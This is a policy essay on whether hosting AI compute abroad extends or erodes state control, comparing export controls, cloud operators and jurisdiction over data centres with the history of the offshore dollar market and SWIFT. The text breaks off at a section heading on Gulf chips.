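# Does Hosting AI Compute Abroad Extend or Erode State Control over Advanced AI?

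## What offshore compute is and what control over it means

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Many of these data centres are outside the country whose firms designed the chips or run the site, and the AI compute they provide is called offshore compute. The supplying state is the country with legal authority over the firms that design, make or operate that compute, most often the United States. The host state is the country where the data centre is located.

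Some people think a state that supplies AI compute keeps control of it abroad through the chips and the cloud companies. Others think that control weakens once the hardware is on foreign soil, or that it passes to the companies and the governments that host them. Finance offers a possible precedent. Banks outside the United States took dollar deposits beyond the reach of American regulators, and the resulting market ended up strengthening American financial power. Whether offshore compute could do the same for the supplying state depends a good deal on what "control" means, and that depends on who does what in a data centre.

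### Who does what in a data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. These calculations make up most of the work in training a model (building it from data) and in inference (running it for users). The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Analysts measure capacity in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, put the world's total at 17.1 million. Chips from Nvidia, an American company, make up over 60% of that, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

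A data centre is a building that supplies AI chips with power, cooling and network connections. The operator runs it, and tenants rent its computing capacity. A cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, rents out capacity over a network. It may own everything it rents out, or it may lease the building from someone else. Tenants matter because most developers of the most advanced AI do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership.

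A tenant also doesn't have to be near the chips. Remote access means using chips over a network without owning or physically possessing them. An engineer in Shanghai can start a training run on machines in Malaysia, with no shipment of chips to China that customs officers could stop.

A hypothetical data centre in Malaysia might have US-designed chips, a Singaporean owner and operator, and a Chinese tenant. The link between American hardware and Chinese AI is already familiar. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argued that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread.

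### Four places where a state can have a hold

Many governments now say they want "compute sovereignty", but it is not obvious what having it would mean. In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu split the idea into three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. They examined nine public cloud providers that together have roughly 70% of the world market.

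Which countries control AI compute depends on whether control means hosting the data centres, owning the firms that run them, or supplying the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that researchers found 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) with AI chips, spread over 33 countries. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have regions run by a domestic firm. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, whoever runs the data centres. The researchers left out smaller local providers, so their census probably understates how much compute some countries have under domestic ownership, but including those providers seems unlikely to change the result for chips.

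The tenant's nationality is another source of control, outside the three-level scheme. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) includes the government of the users' country among those that may assert authority over a site storing their data. In the Malaysian example, four states each have one source of control: Malaysia has the territory, Singapore the operator, the United States the chip supplier and China the tenant. A country that hosts American chips under an American operator has only the territory, unless the tenants are local.

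### A legal claim is not yet control

Richardson and colleagues set out the two grounds for state jurisdiction under international law that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct on its soil or with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own people and companies, even when they act abroad. A company can therefore serve as a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for reaching a site that would otherwise lie outside a government's authority. Several governments can hold valid claims to jurisdiction over the same data centre.

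Richardson and colleagues define actual control by what a government can do, such as compel access to data, restrict the use of compute or enforce compliance. A claim to control is not enough, because a government's ability to do these things depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. They criticise earlier maps of AI infrastructure for treating the country where a data centre is located as the country that controls it.

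Malaysia's case suggests that a state can have legal authority over compute without controlling where it goes. An essay at Tech Policy Press that uses Malaysia as one of its cases distinguishes a state's capacity to carry out its own AI policy from its control over what crosses its borders, including compute. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap only suggests smuggling, because it could also arise from differences in how countries count goods in transit. But if even part of it is smuggling, a great deal of hardware left Malaysia despite the state's undisputed legal authority over it.

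### Denial and supervision

"Control" also covers two quite different powers. Denial is the power to cut a user off from a network, a service or new supplies. Supervision is the power to see what a firm is doing, set conditions and make it comply.

To deny compute, a government only needs to know who the user is and what to withhold. Supervision requires a steady flow of information from inside the firm, people who can interpret it, and penalties short of expulsion. Once a tenant has been forced out and moved to another supplier, the government knows less about the tenant's work than before and has nothing left to withhold. The threat of denial lasts longer, and a government can use it to obtain records or inspections in exchange for chips. Much of the disagreement over offshore compute is about how well that trade works.

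*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes operational control as the ability to observe a system, make decisions, validate them and act. Denial can work without most of the observation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) similarly sorts twenty mechanisms for regulating AI inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen of them rest on technology that major providers already have in production, but this result holds only where the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Ansari rated no mechanism adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer.

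The four governments in the example come out of this very unevenly.

**Malaysia** has the clearest claim to control and the bluntest tools. Its officials can enter the building, seize the machines, have the electricity cut off, or make an operating licence depend on regular reports. But they cannot learn much from an inspection, because a server hall looks the same whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The records that would show the difference belong to the operator, which may keep them in Singapore. Malaysia can therefore cut off the tenant's access entirely, but it relies on the operator's answers to supervise how the tenant uses the machines.

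**Singapore** has power over the operator because the company's head office, directors and bank accounts are within reach of its courts. It can order the operator to identify its customers, keep records and suspend an account. The operator knows who pays, how many chips each customer has and for how long. It also runs the control plane, the management software that allots machines to customers, so it can lock a customer out remotely. It may know little about what a customer uses the chips for if the customer installs its own software and encrypts its data.

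How much the operator can tell a regulator also depends on what the tenant is doing. Ansari points out that customer checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas inference arrives as many small requests, often from other programs. The operator will notice if the Chinese tenant books thousands of chips for three months, but if the tenant resells access to a finished model, the operator sees one customer and may know nothing about the people using the model.

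**The United States** has nobody in the building who answers to it, but it has authority over the chip designer. Through export controls, the rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad, it can refuse the next shipment or attach conditions to it. It sees what the licence application and the sales records disclose. Chips already installed keep working whatever it decides about the next order, so its power of denial is strong over growth and weak over existing capacity. It has supervision only to the extent that the buyer accepts conditions to get more chips. How far American law can reach past the sale, to the Singaporean company and the Chinese tenant, is a harder legal question.

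If an American company operated the same building, the US government would have the control that Singapore has in the example. For that reason, Richardson and colleagues treat operators as a complement to export controls, a way to regulate compute that is already abroad. US companies operate 48%, by investment value, of the 775 non-American projects in their dataset.

**China** has no control over the land, the machines or the operator. If any of the other three governments forces the site to close to Chinese customers, Beijing can do little more than protest. But the tenant is a Chinese company, and it knows more about the computation than anyone else, including what the model is for, what data went into it and where the model weights are. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run it. China, like the United States, has laws that compel its companies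 to comply with government requests for data wherever they store it. Beijing can therefore require the tenant to report on the computation, send the weights to China or stop.

The United States can deny this site chips but can barely supervise the work done there. The Chinese government, which American chip controls aim to hold back, has the best view of that work. A Singaporean regulator could provide some of the missing supervision if Singapore wanted it to and the operator cooperated.

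### Where the compute is

How much this matters depends on how much of the world's compute is offshore. The latest estimate is Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* data on chip imports, first published on 27 October 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch AI works mainly from customs records and uses the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most shipments start there.

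An older approach adds up individual clusters, which are groups of chips wired to work together, using public information about each. Epoch AI estimates in its documentation, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, that its dataset covers only 10–20% of world cluster performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same dataset and treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

| Source | Date | What it measures | United States | China | Everywhere else |
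|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports | 2022 to 2026 | AI compute by destination, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% | about 18% (the remainder) |
| 何, on the same data | First half of 2026 | New AI compute | 78% | no separate figure | 22% including China |
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Performance of known clusters | about 75% | 15% | about 10% (the remainder) |
| ITPro, on the Oxford census | 2025 | Cloud regions with AI chips, nine providers | 26 of 132 | 22 of 132 | 84 of 132, with 27 in the EU |
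| Richardson and colleagues, citing Synergy Research Group | 2025 | Compute capacity of all kinds | 54% | no figure | 46% including China |

The two Epoch AI methods use quite different evidence but produce estimates of the American share within a few points of each other, which is a good reason to trust the result. The low American count in the Oxford census is consistent with this, because the census gives a modest cloud region in Brazil the same weight as a huge one in Virginia. China's share is harder to measure. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but a much smaller share of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute China had.

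Outside those two countries, compute is thinly spread. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the European Union has less than 5% of total high-performance compute, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation.

All of these figures describe location, which is only one of the four holds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the cluster data, notes that a chip's location does not determine who uses it, since many systems are open to remote customers. Ownership also differs from location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of that compute is abroad.

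Applying an 18% share to Stanford HAI's world total would put very roughly three million H100-equivalents outside both the United States and China. That is a lot of compute, but its share of the world total was shrinking in the first half of 2026, when countries other than the United States took 22% of new AI compute, compared with 28% over the whole period since 2022.

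## How offshore dollars came to strengthen US financial power

Offshore dollars, or eurodollars, are dollar deposits and loans that banks book outside the United States. The name has nothing to do with the euro, and a dollar deposit in Singapore is as much a eurodollar as one in London. This market strengthened US financial power mostly because of how dollar payments are processed, so it helps to follow one payment from start to finish.

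### A dollar payment from London to London

Suppose a Norwegian shipping company owes $10 million to a Greek shipyard. Both keep dollar accounts at non-American banks in London, the shipping company at Bank A and the shipyard at Bank B. Gruson's *The U.S. Jurisdiction Over Transfers of U.S. Dollars Between Foreigners* (2004) traces the usual route of such a payment.

1. The shipping company tells Bank A to pay. Its deposit is really a promise by Bank A to pay it dollars, and Bank A now promises it $10 million less.
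2. Bank A has a dollar account of its own at a bank in New York, known as its correspondent bank. It sends the correspondent an instruction, normally over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for cross-border payments.
3. Bank A's correspondent pays Bank B's correspondent, which is also in New York. It uses either Fedwire, which moves balances between accounts at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), or CHIPS, a clearing house that adds up its members' payments over the day and settles only the differences, through Fedwire.
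4. Bank B's correspondent credits Bank B, and Bank B credits the shipyard.

Neither firm has an account in the United States or needs to know that the payment went there. But the middle step of the payment is a set of entries in the books of New York banks. American law applies to that step, so an American freeze order can stop the payment there.

Banks can avoid this in two ways. If Banks A and B both have dollar accounts at a third bank outside the United States, that bank can move the money between them. If the two firms use the same London bank, it only has to change two entries in its own books. Some balance in New York still backs the deposits, but it doesn't move, and Gruson concluded that US freeze orders do not cover such transfers. Both methods require the two sides to share a bank, so a bank with customers all over the world can't rely on them for long.

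In New York, Fedwire handles about $4.3 trillion a day and CHIPS another $1.8 trillion, according to *Coercion and currency de-risking as drivers of economic disorder*, a pair of papers by Evans, Davies and Farrell for the British Academy. Payments that neither start nor end in dollars often pass through these systems too. Someone who changes yen into pesos usually goes through dollars, because the dollar markets are easier to trade in.

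### Why the market grew

In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to hold dollars but feared that Washington might freeze them. European banks offered a safer place to keep them. Dollar business in London attracted the banks because it was outside American capital controls and banking rules (Coppola, Krishnamurthy and Xu 2025, *Currency Development Through Liquidity Provision*).

British policy also helped the market grow. In 1957, during a run on the pound, the government restricted the use of sterling credit to finance trade between other countries. Financing that trade had been a good part of the City of London's business, and some banks kept it by lending dollars instead. In the US, Regulation Q capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, so whenever market rates rose above the cap, a London bank could offer more than a New York bank for the same dollars.

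Many central bankers disliked the new eurodollar market and tried to restrain it, according to Phenomenal World's *Trump's Dollar* (2026). In the 1970s, after the United States ended the dollar's link to gold, they began to endorse dollar lending by non-American banks. Coppola and colleagues estimate that by the late 1980s the eurodollar market was about 1.6 times the size of the US domestic money supply, broadly measured. According to *The Global Domain of the Dollar*, the dollar debts of non-bank borrowers outside the United States came to $12.7 trillion in 2019, which was roughly 18% of the combined GDP of all countries except the United States. The paper adds that for most of its history the market has mainly connected non-American lenders with non-American borrowers.

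Governments could not easily close the offshore dollar market, but watching it, or shutting one bank out of it, was much easier. No government had planned the market either, so bankers understandably thought that governments had lost control. Walter Wriston, who ran Citibank from 1967 to 1984, became the best-known advocate of this view. His 1992 book *The Twilight of Sovereignty* argued that electronic markets moved money and information faster than any government could manage, and punished governments for bad policies.

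### Hubs, and what a government can do with them

Wriston's own bank helped bring about the change. In the 1970s First National City Bank, which later became Citibank, developed a messaging system called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. They didn't want to depend on a competitor, so a group of European and American banks built SWIFT together and put its headquarters near Brussels, away from the rivalry between London and New York. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use this history to explain how private networks become instruments of state power.

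Their argument starts with how businesses choose networks. A bank gains more from a network that many other banks already use, so newcomers join the biggest one and make it bigger. SWIFT began in 1977 with roughly 500 firms in 22 countries, and by 2016 it had some 11,000 institutions in more than 200. In 1997 the European Commission treated it as a monopoly and made it admit more banks, which left even more of them dependent on it. After that, a bank that left on its own would have lost its connection to all the banks that stayed.

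Networks like this send most of their traffic through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub gains two powers. It can collect information from whatever passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch all the inmates. It can also keep others out of the hub or penalise them for how they use it, a form of denial called the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect provides the information that supervision needs, although watching a bank does not by itself change what the bank does.

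To use a hub on its territory as a source of power, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman illustrate this with the internet, where a great deal of the world's data passes through American companies. The US government could collect information from these companies, but it had few legal tools for making them cut foreigners off, and it had spent years urging other countries to keep the internet open. Farrell and Newman therefore find a panopticon effect but no chokepoint effect.

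In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT found the demand hard to resist because it kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia. The Treasury then secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist money.

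Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012 over Iran's nuclear programme. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions had been using the network. After a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself, the European Union ordered it to disconnect the banks on the EU's sanctions list, including Iran's central bank. Iranian negotiators later made reconnection one of their main demands.

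Events in 2018 suggest that the United States can bring about a cut-off of this kind without European agreement. Farrell and Newman thought both had to agree, because SWIFT is exposed to both jurisdictions. In 2018, the United States had left the nuclear agreement and was threatening SWIFT with sanctions, while the EU opposed using the network against Iran again. SWIFT disconnected the main Iranian banks, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

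The hubs were in place well before 2001, and for a good two decades the United States had most of the means but chose not to use them much. Until then, according to Evans and colleagues, Treasury officials had seen an open financial system as an American interest and had kept the security agencies away from it.

### Iran, Libya and the limits of a freeze

The United States sometimes used a cruder power, its authority over American banks abroad. In November 1979, after Iranian students took the staff of the US embassy in Tehran hostage, President Carter froze Iran's assets. According to *Chase Manhattan Bank v. State of Iran*, Iran's central bank had about $39 million at Chase in New York and $315 million at Chase in London. The freeze also covered the London deposits, because the branch belonged to an American bank. The Treasury then allowed the foreign branches of American banks to take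 what Iran owed them out of the frozen accounts.

All of this depended on Iran having chosen an American bank, not on payments clearing in New York. It was unclear whether an English court would have accepted it, and the settlement that freed the hostages in January 1981 came before any had ruled.

Libya obtained the court ruling that Iran did not. At 4.10 p.m. on 8 January 1986, President Reagan froze Libyan government property, including anything held by overseas branches of American banks. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank had $131.5 million at the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. It also claimed $161.4 million that Bankers Trust should have moved from the Libyan bank's New York account to London at 2 p.m. that day under a standing arrangement. Britain had imposed no freeze, so repayment was illegal in New York but legal in London, according to the law journal note *Freezing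 Foreign Bank Accounts*.

An English court decided *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust* in September 1987, and the case was published in the law reports in 1989. English law governed the London account, and it excuses a debtor from paying if payment necessarily involves an act that is illegal where the debtor must do it. The High Court's *Celestial Aviation Services Limited v UniCredit Bank AG (London Branch)* (2023) describes how lawyers on both sides of a later dispute read the judge's reasoning. In their reading, a transfer through the American clearing system would have involved an act in New York, so the freeze would have excused the bank from making it. But Bankers Trust could hand over banknotes in London or pay in sterling, and neither required an act in New York, so it had to pay.

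According to Ellinger's *Banks and Extra-Territorial Orders*, the London court in a second Libyan case, against the bank Manufacturers Hanover, largely followed this ruling. Gruson reported in 2004 that the US government had not since then publicly tried to enforce its freeze orders on dollar transfers made wholly abroad.

Still, the ruling was a smaller defeat for the United States than it sounds. Libya waited 21 months for its $292 million, and Bankers Trust was preparing an appeal when the US Treasury licensed it to repay the money, according to *US Allows Bankers Trust to Repay Libya* (1987) in the newsletter MEES. Nobody therefore found out whether an American bank would have obeyed an English court against its own government's orders.

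Bankers Trust had also told the Federal Reserve about the state of the Libyan bank's account, both the day before the freeze and on the day itself. *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co* (1988), a note on the judgment, records that the Libyan bank sued for breach of confidence and lost because the disclosure had caused it no loss. Long before it had SWIFT's records, the United States could find out about a foreign customer's dollars just by asking an American bank.

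The Celestial dispute shows how US sanctions affected a dollar debt in London a generation later. UniCredit, a German bank, owed about $69 million through its London branch to a group of Irish companies that had leased aircraft to Russian airlines. Sberbank, a Russian bank, had issued the guarantees behind the debt, and after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 UniCredit refused to pay, citing British, European and American sanctions. Britain licensed the payment that October. UniCredit then paid some of the money in dollars and the rest in sterling, through non-American banks in London, to avoid any connection with the United States. It had applied for an American licence in April 2022 and still had no answer when the High Court gave judgment eleven months later.

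On appeal in 2024, UniCredit's argument that American law excused it failed because the bank hadn't made a reasonable effort to get the American licence. According to the Brick Court Chambers summary, the court left open whether payment through a correspondent in New York counts as an act done there. So the question that the Libyan case raised is still not fully settled in English law. UniCredit preferred to change currency rather than test that question.

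### BNP Paribas and the power of a fine

Sterling was enough to settle one debt, but a big international bank can't run its whole business without dollars. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid $8.9 billion in fines for handling dollar transactions with Sudan, Iran and Cuba in breach of US sanctions. Commerzbank of Germany paid $1.45 billion the next year. According to Evans and colleagues, the legal theory behind such cases is that American jurisdiction covers any transaction that passes through the US financial system, even briefly. When Standard Chartered, a British bank, came under investigation, New York State's financial regulator threatened to revoke its New York licence.

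Fines like these did more than a freeze could, because fear of a fine also affects payments that officials never see. Foreign banks bought screening software, hired compliance staff, and began to avoid customers whose own controls looked weak. Many went further than American rules required. By the mid-2010s officials were worried that banks were refusing innocent business and that some poor countries might lose access to the payment system. Evans and colleagues also note that the legal basis for many US actions against foreigners was surprisingly weak. This hardly mattered, because no bank wanted to risk losing dollar clearing by challenging the US in court.

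American law gives the Treasury options short of cutting a foreign bank off. Under Section 311 of the Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, it can declare a foreign bank, a type of account or a whole country a "primary money laundering concern". It can then make American banks keep records of transactions, find out who really owns the accounts, identify the foreign bank's own customers, or close the correspondent account. These powers come fairly close to letting the Treasury supervise a foreign bank through its American correspondents. The announcement alone can damage a bank, as when an early measure against one that did business with North Korea set off a run by its depositors.

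The results for foreign policy are much less impressive. Evans and colleagues concede that financial measures often worked worse in practice than in theory. When Washington sanctioned Russia in 2022, it had to let Europe keep paying for Russian gas. Any chokepoint that a country's own allies use is limited in this way. The evidence is strong for American power over banks but weaker for power over the governments that those banks serve.

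### Credit that Washington did not control

The United States could punish a bank for serving a prohibited customer, but that power did not also let it control how much the bank lent. A London bank that makes a dollar loan usually credits the borrower with a new deposit, and the balance it keeps in New York may be far smaller than the deposits it owes. The rules on such lending were mostly those of the bank's home and host countries, whose supervisors eventually agreed on common standards.

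Host states could sometimes decide whether offshore dollars were repaid. In 1983 the Philippines, short of foreign currency, restricted the repayment of dollar deposits to foreigners, and a Wells Fargo subsidiary could not get all its money back from Citibank's branch in Manila. When the dispute reached the US Supreme Court, the US government supported Citibank. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (1989) called it at best doubtful that Citibank had to repay the deposits from assets outside the Philippines. In effect, the government was arguing that offshore depositors accept the risks of the country they choose.

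European banks had borrowed short-term dollars to buy American mortgage securities, and in 2007, as house prices fell, private lenders stopped lending to them. The banks needed dollars, which their own central banks could not create. In December 2007 the Federal Reserve opened swap lines of $20 billion with the European Central Bank and $4 billion with the Swiss National Bank, according to McCauley (2022). In a swap, the Fed exchanges dollars for the other central bank's currency, and the two reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and takes the loss if they fail. McCauley describes the European Central Bank in this role as a thirteenth Federal Reserve district, alongside the twelve in the United States. In 2008 and again in 2020, the Fed lent through such lines without a fixed limit.

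One reading is that the offshore market left the United States with little choice. Foreign banks had run up dollar debts that the Fed did not supervise, and the Fed had to support them or let the panic spread to the United States. Its motives were partly domestic. Boston University's *The Offshore Dollar and US Policy* explains that the swaps also served the Fed's monetary mandate by lowering a benchmark dollar interest rate that the run had pushed up. Washington had also helped to create the problem. At the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session Three* (2024), McCauley said that US policy had in some ways encouraged dollars to move offshore.

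The other reading is that swap lines give the Fed power, because it decides who gets unlimited ones and no other institution can make that offer. The euro area, Japan and Britain have them. Phenomenal World ranks China, India and the other large emerging economies lower, since they have no swap lines but can raise emergency dollars against the US government bonds they own. Many poorer countries have to rely on the International Monetary Fund. The Fed could use its power to refuse help, although it has so far used it mainly to calm markets.

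I think the two readings are compatible, and under either one the dollar system has a weakness. The Fed has no formal mandate to act as the world's central bank, so it must justify every rescue as serving American interests. A government that saw foreign lending as a burden could make that much harder.

### Could offshore dollars do without New York?

Coppola and colleagues ask when a dollar system could work entirely outside the reach of American sanctions. A small bond sale prompted the question. In November 2024, China sold $2 billion of dollar bonds that settle and trade in Dubai and Hong Kong, and investors bid for $40 billion. By the end of the month, China's five-year dollar bonds yielded 0.24 percentage points less than US Treasury bonds, whereas four years earlier they had yielded 0.24 points more.

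Such bonds could support payments that do not pass through New York. In the paper's example, which involves no American institution at any stage, a bank outside the Western system buys $100 million of the bonds and issues $80 million of dollar deposits against them. When one customer pays another $10 million, the bank changes two entries in its books. When the bonds fall due, China sells the bank new ones and uses the proceeds to repay the old.

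The model then asks who would use this system. Let *M* be the number of users. Each has some preference for offshore over onshore dollars, and Δ(*M*) is the preference of the last one to join. It falls as *M* grows, because those who fear sanctions most join first. Users also benefit from liquidity, the ease of finding somebody to trade with. This benefit, *t*(*M*, λ), grows faster and faster as more people join, and λ measures how good the settlement technology is. If *f* is the fee that banks charge, people join until

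Δ(*M*) + *t*(*M*, λ) = *f*.

Banks can only issue deposits in proportion to the safe bonds they hold. When bonds are scarce, banks can charge a fee, and competition between them pushes the price of the bonds above face value.

The outcome depends on the supply of bonds:

- With few bonds, only people with a strong fear of sanctions take part. They pay for the privilege, so the bonds sell at a premium. Coppola and colleagues think that the world is here now.
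- With a middling supply, there are enough bonds for everyone who fears sanctions, and the premium disappears. The market is still too small to attract anybody else, and nobody has a reason to issue more. The system gets stuck.
- With a very large supply, the market is liquid enough to draw in people who would otherwise prefer onshore dollars. The premium returns, and the system keeps itself going.

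The middle case protects the United States. To overcome this obstacle, China would have to push its banks and state agencies to issue dollar bonds at a loss, or convince investors that a liquid market would develop. But the obstacle shrinks as fear of sanctions spreads, especially among people who had never worried about them, and in some versions of the model it disappears. The model formalizes a familiar warning that each use of the dollar as a weapon gives others a reason to stop using it. After Western governments froze more than $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, Russia, China and India all put more effort into payment systems that avoid American infrastructure.

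There is little evidence that this has got very far. A $2 billion bond is less than 0.02% of the dollar debt that borrowers outside the United States had in 2019, and a few eager buyers could move its price. The model also predicts a premium at both the beginning and the end of the process, so a low yield alone doesn't show which stage the market has reached. Coppola and colleagues therefore look for three signs together: a lasting premium, much heavier trading, and users with no particular fear of sanctions. The model gives no figure for the scale required, but they call it "quantitatively vast".

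The old eurodollar market, which Soviet-bloc depositors had helped to start, did reach that scale, and then it merged with the onshore market. As the United States relaxed its banking rules, holders no longer cared much where their dollars were, and by the early 1990s the distinction between offshore and onshore dollars had practically disappeared. The combined dollar system still cleared in New York.

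### Conditions that turned the offshore market into a source of power

- Users had to keep coming back. Most payments between customers of different banks ended in accounts in New York, so the United States had a new chance to look or refuse with every payment.
- The traffic went through very few hubs, and each bank that joined them made it costlier for the others to leave.
- The United States had legal authority over those hubs, over something they needed (such as SWIFT's data centre in Virginia), or over the American banks that dealt with them. Where it lacked authority, allies often had it.
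- American agencies had the legal powers, the records and the staff to give orders to the hubs and to punish banks that ignored them.
- Foreign banks stood to lose more by giving up dollars than by obeying, because no other currency or payment system was as useful to them.
- In a panic, only the Federal Reserve could supply dollars without limit, and it chose which central banks could have them.
- Dependence came first. Washington tolerated the market, and at times encouraged it, for decades before it made heavy use of the power that the market gave it.

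## The case that compute abroad extends the supplying state's control

In the first half of 2025 the United States reversed its policy on how much AI compute other countries should have. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion framework, which capped chip exports to most of the world. In May the Trump administration rescinded it and announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued that besides protecting its lead, the country had "a duty to promote American technological leadership".

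*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) makes the fullest case for this kind of export. Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the country at the centre of the world's AI deployment can set use policies, security requirements and monitoring rules for everyone who depends on it. The model is the dollar, and the main example is the removal of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012. That example is weaker than Egan suggests, because disconnecting the banks took an order from the European Union. Egan would keep the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies, while American companies sold less powerful "subfrontier" compute to everybody else.

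The position rests on four claims:

- Foreign governments and companies need American chips and cloud services.
- A customer that the United States refuses will build or buy elsewhere, probably from China, and Washington will then have no hold on it.
- When foreigners rent compute, the chips stay within reach and the tenant stays visible.
- Because customers need the chips, the United States can attach conditions to them.

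### Need, and the alternative supplier

The evidence for dependence is strong. Egan reports that Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI graphics processors in data centres, and that four American companies have 66% of the world cloud market. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has worked closely with Washington to keep those machines from China.

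But customers who resent their dependence look for alternatives, and China has the most reason to. Its state semiconductor fund is spending close to $100 billion. Beijing has told its technology companies to use more Chinese chips, and it responded coolly when the Trump administration offered to sell it Nvidia's H200. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) judges that American leverage from chip licences is waning for this reason.

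Egan replies that a customer can switch AI models fairly easily, whereas data centres and the power plants that feed them tie it to a supplier for years. This seems only partly right. Yu (2026), drawing on experience in aircraft finance, points out in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* that the building may last for decades but the processors lose their economic value much sooner. The owner therefore has to buy new chips, which helps the existing seller, but it could also choose a different seller each time.

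Egan points to the Digital Silk Road, China's programme for building digital infrastructure abroad, as a sign of where refused customers would go. Many countries accepted inferior Chinese equipment because the alternatives cost too much or were too complicated to get. Huawei still makes 30% of the world's telecommunications equipment, despite a long American campaign against it. BT, the British telecoms company, estimated that removing Huawei's equipment from its network would cost about $646 million.

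Refusing to supply customers is fairly safe if they can't do without American chips, because they will wait or accept the terms, but the threat of refusal is empty if they can easily turn to China. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers currently have very few AI chips to export, which suggests that customers who are refused today would mostly go without.

Egan's answer is that dependence is high now but may not last, so the United States should fill the market before Chinese suppliers have much to sell. This is a coherent argument for exporting early but a weaker one for exporting on easy terms, since the seller's bargaining position is best while the buyer has no alternative.

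### What renting leaves within reach

Chinese companies can legally rent American chips in both foreign and American data centres. According to Tan, Washington allowed this for so long partly because BIS controls exports, and a chip that an American company buys for use in the United States is not an export. BIS could have written limits on renting into the licences for chips in foreign data centres, but it chose not to under both Biden and Trump.

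Tan infers a strategy from that choice, though without citing any official who describes one. On Tan's reading, renting lets the US government observe Chinese technology companies and keeps those companies paying for American technology. It also lets Washington cut off access later if Chinese AI starts to look more dangerous.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country, so an agency could learn something about how capable Chinese developers are from the work they do on rented machines. Nobody outside government knows how much agencies actually learn this way, and Tan calls the value of this intelligence an open question.

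Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy. Tan replies that they have the technical ability to do so. A more serious problem is where Chinese companies rent. Information about their renting inside the United States is scarce, but Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres in third countries because American agencies can collect less information there. If so, Washington has the least information about the places where Chinese companies rent the most compute. It could still ask a foreign operator for customer records when that operator next applies for chips, but the records would identify the customers and reveal little about their work.

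The power to cut tenants off has a different weakness. Washington can use it only once, because Chinese companies would then have every reason to move to their own chips faster. Cutting tenants off would also end Washington's ability to see what they do with the compute, so a government that values that information has a continuing reason not to act. Meanwhile, the tenants keep training models, which is the main argument that hosting compute abroad erodes control.

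Supporters of tighter rules argue that closing the rental market would strengthen American leverage. While Chinese companies can rent compute, they have less need to buy chips, so a licence to buy them is worth less in a negotiation. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate renting. Tan notes that the threat of regulation could be useful even if BIS never issued a rule, and concludes that the United States will eventually need some restriction if it means to keep China from frontier AI.

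### Conditions on the Gulf's chips

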